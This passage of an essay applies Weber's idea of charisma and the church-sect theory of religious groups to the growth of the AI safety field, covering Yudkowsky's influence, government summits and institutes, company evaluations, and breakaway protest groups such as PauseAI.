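Technical results now change minds as well. When forecasters moved their forecasts earlier in November 2026, they cited METR's measurements at Anthropic rather than an essay by Yudkowsky. Outsiders had to take the redacted evidence on trust, but they trusted METR as an organisation and would probably have done so whichever of its staff had written the report.

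Weber expected routinization to cause conflict between people with personal charisma and people who hold offices. Early Quakers, for instance, despised salaried preachers as "hirelings". Yudkowsky's scorn for AI companies' safety plans looks rather similar, but he also has technical reasons for thinking the plans will fail.

These changes don't prove that the field began with charismatic leadership, because any field with thousands of workers needs payrolls and entry requirements. Climate science also acquired funders, training programmes and official assessments as it grew, without a leader like Yudkowsky.

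### How to tell whether charisma has gone

Researchers could test for charisma with the method that Yudkowsky praised in 2007, by showing three groups of readers the same unfamiliar argument about AI under his name, Christiano's name or no name. If, to use invented figures, the average p(doom) afterwards was 40% among readers who saw Yudkowsky's name and 30% among those who saw none, his name would have raised the average by ten points. Some of that increase could be reasonable trust in a person who has studied the subject for decades, so the researchers should also show some readers his failed forecasts. If the increase was just as large among those readers, devotion would be a better explanation than trust in his record.

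Another good test of Yudkowsky's charisma would be to see how people reacted if he announced, without giving reasons, that AI was safe. If hardly anyone's estimate of the risk changed, he would have little charisma left. The same would be true if he stopped writing and the field's hiring, grants and research went on as before. Most of that work probably would continue, since METR, Coefficient Giving and the AI companies don't depend on him, though his absence might affect LessWrong more.

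Ordinary intellectual influence can explain most of what his readers do, including why they use his vocabulary, why Christiano could accept 19 of his points and reject 27 others, and why an argument disappeared after critics attacked it. It does less to explain why one reader wanted to know how to serve the new strategy, or why a researcher may have needed someone of Christiano's rank to disagree first. Weber's theory does explain such people, but nobody has counted how many there are.

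## From the fringe to government and industry

In 2005 few people outside Yudkowsky's circle took the danger of superintelligence seriously. By late 2026 governments and AI companies were paying people to work on it. Many religious groups have also moved from the fringe toward the mainstream, and sociologists have a theory about how such groups change as they do.

### Sects and churches

*Sects and Cults* describes how Ernst Troeltsch, a German theologian and associate of Weber's, contrasted two kinds of Christian group. A *church* compromises with society. It baptizes nearly everyone as a baby, has a hierarchy of clergy, and "utilizes the State and the ruling classes", as Troeltsch put it (quoted in *Church-sect typology*). People join a *sect* by choice. Its members hold strictly to their beliefs, keep some distance from the rest of society, and object to the church's compromises.

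In 1929 the American theologian H. Richard Niebuhr argued that sects soon begin to accept the society they once rejected, because strict habits make members richer and their children never chose the faith. Niebuhr thought no sect could stay strict beyond its founding generation, though the Amish and the Jehovah's Witnesses have. When a group softens, members who think it has given up too much often leave and start a stricter one.

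Sociologists disagreed for decades about which features make a group a sect. Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge proposed a single measure, the group's tension with the society around it. *Sectarian Groups and Social Issues* (Lawson 2001) lists its three parts: *difference* in beliefs and habits, *separation* from outsiders, and mutual *antagonism*.

The early Seventh-day Adventists showed all three strongly. They kept Saturday as the Sabbath when most Americans worked six days a week, settled around their own schools and sanitariums, and called other Protestant churches "the whore of Babylon". During the Civil War they refused to fight. But by the Second World War they were training their young men as medics under regular army officers, and the church paper's preferred term for them was "conscientious cooperators". After their medical school sought accreditation, their colleges had to do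 the same, so they sent teachers to secular universities for doctorates. Lawson also writes that the church's relief agency later accepted so much US government money that it became, in many ways, an arm of American foreign policy.

If AI safety is following the same path, its demands should have softened as it gained acceptance, paid professionals should have replaced volunteers, and breakaway groups should be calling for the old rigour. In *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements*, Pitchford, Bader and Stark attribute the softening in religious groups to self-interest. Members with money and status have the most control over a group, and they want a religion that allows them the expensive houses they can afford.

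The theory has problems even when sociologists apply it to religions. The *Church-Sect Theory* entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society reports complaints that the theory is vague and describes groups without explaining them. But these predictions are specific enough to check.

### From Puerto Rico to the Paris Call

*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as a landmark for people who wanted AI to be safe. After a second conference at Asilomar, California, in 2017, several thousand AI researchers signed a list of principles. By then the field of AI safety had a research centre at Berkeley, the Centre for Human-Compatible AI.

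Governments mostly became involved after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The one-sentence statement on extinction came out the following May, and its signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In November 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute that week.

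Six months later, a bipartisan group of US senators published a plan for AI policy. It got attention for its focus on innovation, but Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, points to its section on guarding against AI risks as a sign of the safety community's influence.

Both governments then dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. In February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the US one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The new names marked a change of emphasis more than an end to the work, and the British institute still tests models for dangerous behaviour.

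Companies' support also fluctuated. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence, then disbanded the team within a year. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

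On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

### How the network works

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, and her colleagues studied how the field of AI safety grew. They looked at web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their 2024 paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they call the field an *epistemic community*, meaning people who share values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge.

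They imagine a computer science student who wants to do some good. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and decides to make a career of reducing AI risk. She takes a job at a company that builds language models and keeps reading the research posted on the forums in her spare time. She eventually realizes that the community that shaped her career is also shaping what companies, universities and governments think about AI.

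Ahmed began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into effective altruism and longtermism through his company FTX's Future Fund. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she said that some computer science professors took the fund's money to get out of a semester's teaching, without looking into the ideology behind it. Other people told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023, but the community grew.

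In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed describes people in the AI safety community posting research on forums without peer review and building on one another's posts very quickly, because they think the matter is urgent. The community also has its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations. A pollster can ask how many people think AI will kill us all, then send the result to journalists and policymakers. Ahmed thinks the community is using these institutions as they were designed to be used, not distorting them.

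Ahmed is a critic of the field, and her paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power whose contributors reviewed one another's work. Her account is still useful because the field's members could accept most of it. They do recruit students, fund professors and lobby governments, as the environmental movement does. Her study is better evidence of how the ideas spread than of why governments accepted them.

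### Did the claims get softer?

Some public demands are mild. The extinction statement didn't propose any particular law, and the Paris Call lets its signers decide when testing is appropriate. Even protesters against superintelligence have made "hedged demands", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts writers on AI into five camps. The "Pragmatic Safety Establishment" thinks people can build AGI safely with the right institutions and safeguards, while the "High P(doom)ers" think superintelligence kills everyone by default.

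But a field's average view can become milder without anyone in it changing their mind. If ten founders put p(doom) at 95% and 90 newcomers arrive who put it at 20%, the average falls from 95% to 27.5% (0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 20%).

Yudkowsky's institute, the field's oldest organisation, seems to have become stricter while a milder profession grew up around it. The institute once planned to build a superintelligence itself, and now wants governments to stop everyone from building one. In *The Problem*, it complains that AI companies and researchers "are not approaching this problem in an effective and serious way", a passage quoted in Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By*.

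Warnings from inside the companies also grew sharper in 2026, although the theory predicts that they would fade. Coxon's warning in September was one example. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others said that training should stop.

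These employees are like the people with expensive houses, because many hold shares that would lose value if their companies stopped training models. By Pitchford and colleagues' reasoning, they should prefer a doctrine that lets them carry on. A critic could answer that they already have such a doctrine, since most of them say the work is dangerous and keep doing it. That is a fair point about their conduct, but it doesn't explain why they would make their own products sound so frightening to regulators.

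### Professionals and breakaways

The prediction about paid professionals came true. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 (roughly 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290). The definition of safety includes work on securing powerful models against misuse, and many of the researchers may therefore have no connection with LessWrong or effective altruism.

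This success is weak evidence, because any growing field hires people. Yudkowsky also wanted his institute to pay its full-time workers from the start, so AI safety never had a principled objection to salaries to abandon later.

The profession is still separate from others in some ways. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, though nine openly discussed their own limitations. The sample is tiny, and only one person coded it, but if the pattern holds, the field now pays professional salaries but has not yet developed a profession's habits of checking its claims.

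Some groups have also broken away. PauseAI began in 2023, the year of the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and the more radical Stop AI followed. Both think the established field is too comfortable with the AI companies. In Stark's terms, a group that splits off because its parent isn't strict enough is a sect movement.

The protesters are not seeking a return to the movement's old rigour, though. The first singularitarians wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and nobody on their mailing list had to promise not to build it. Many of the protesters are also newcomers who never belonged to the field they are supposed to have left. Transformer reported that some of the angry public celebrated the attack on Altman's home, while AI safety insiders condemned it, as did PauseAI.

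Anthropic more closely resembles a sect that broke away and then softened. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't careful enough, and within a few years they were running one of the largest AI companies. If Anthropic employees who want to halt training now leave to start a stricter group, the cycle will repeat.

Most dissenting AI employees seem to have stayed in their jobs so far. *Sects and Cults* offers a better parallel for them in the religious orders. Monks and friars objected to the church's compromises from inside it, and the church absorbed their energy. The early Franciscans stayed in the church partly because of their founder's character, but later quarrels over how far to conform ended in schism and heresy. Nobody has published a count of the AI employees who want training to stop, so it is too early to say whether they are a faction or a few unhappy people at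 each company.

### Tension that rose with acceptance

AI safety's tension with society has fallen in some respects and risen in others.

| Part of tension | Around 2005 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | Very few AI researchers discussed extinction | Leading researchers, company heads and some governments discuss it |
| Separation | A tiny institute with few ties to universities | Staff in companies and government, but still many of the field's own funders and forums |
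| Antagonism | Little, since hardly anyone had heard of the field | Open conflict with politicians, accelerationists and critics in AI ethics |

Contrary to expectation, antagonism did not fall with the rest, because acceptance made the field worth attacking. Presidents had no reason to comment on Yudkowsky's mailing list, but in September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. By November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

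The companies fit the theory even less well. A sect usually makes peace with businesses and governments that already exist, as the Adventists did with the army. In AI, people who took superintelligence seriously founded several of the leading companies themselves, on the grounds that somebody careful should develop a dangerous technology. Torres told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came directly out of the TESCREAL movement. That overstates how much the founders agreed, but the order of events is about right.

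### A specialist worry that became a job

A simpler explanation is that a few people worried about machines that didn't exist yet, and when the machines started to arrive, institutions hired people who had been thinking about them. Computer security grew in much the same way once businesses and governments depended on networks, and that growth can be explained without Troeltsch's theory of churches and sects.

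This account fits the timing better. Niebuhr's sects gain acceptance as they become more like everyone else, but AI safety gained most of its acceptance in the year after ChatGPT, when its members had hardly changed. Lawson describes a similar case among Adventists, whose trouble over the Saturday Sabbath mostly ended in the 1930s because employers adopted the five-day week, not because Adventists agreed to work on Saturdays. Stark and Bainbridge's measure shows that tension fell, but not whether the group or the society around it changed.

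The plainer account does less to explain who got the jobs. Before ChatGPT, researchers in AI ethics had spent years documenting discrimination and surveillance by systems already in use, yet Silva found that safety papers overtook ethics papers. Ahmed's network could explain this, because it had money, trained recruits and people already working in the companies. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Alternatively, rapid progress may have made the larger danger look more pressing. Even without the fellowships, Britain and the United States would probably have set up offices to test AI after ChatGPT, but those offices might have had different staff and tested for different things.
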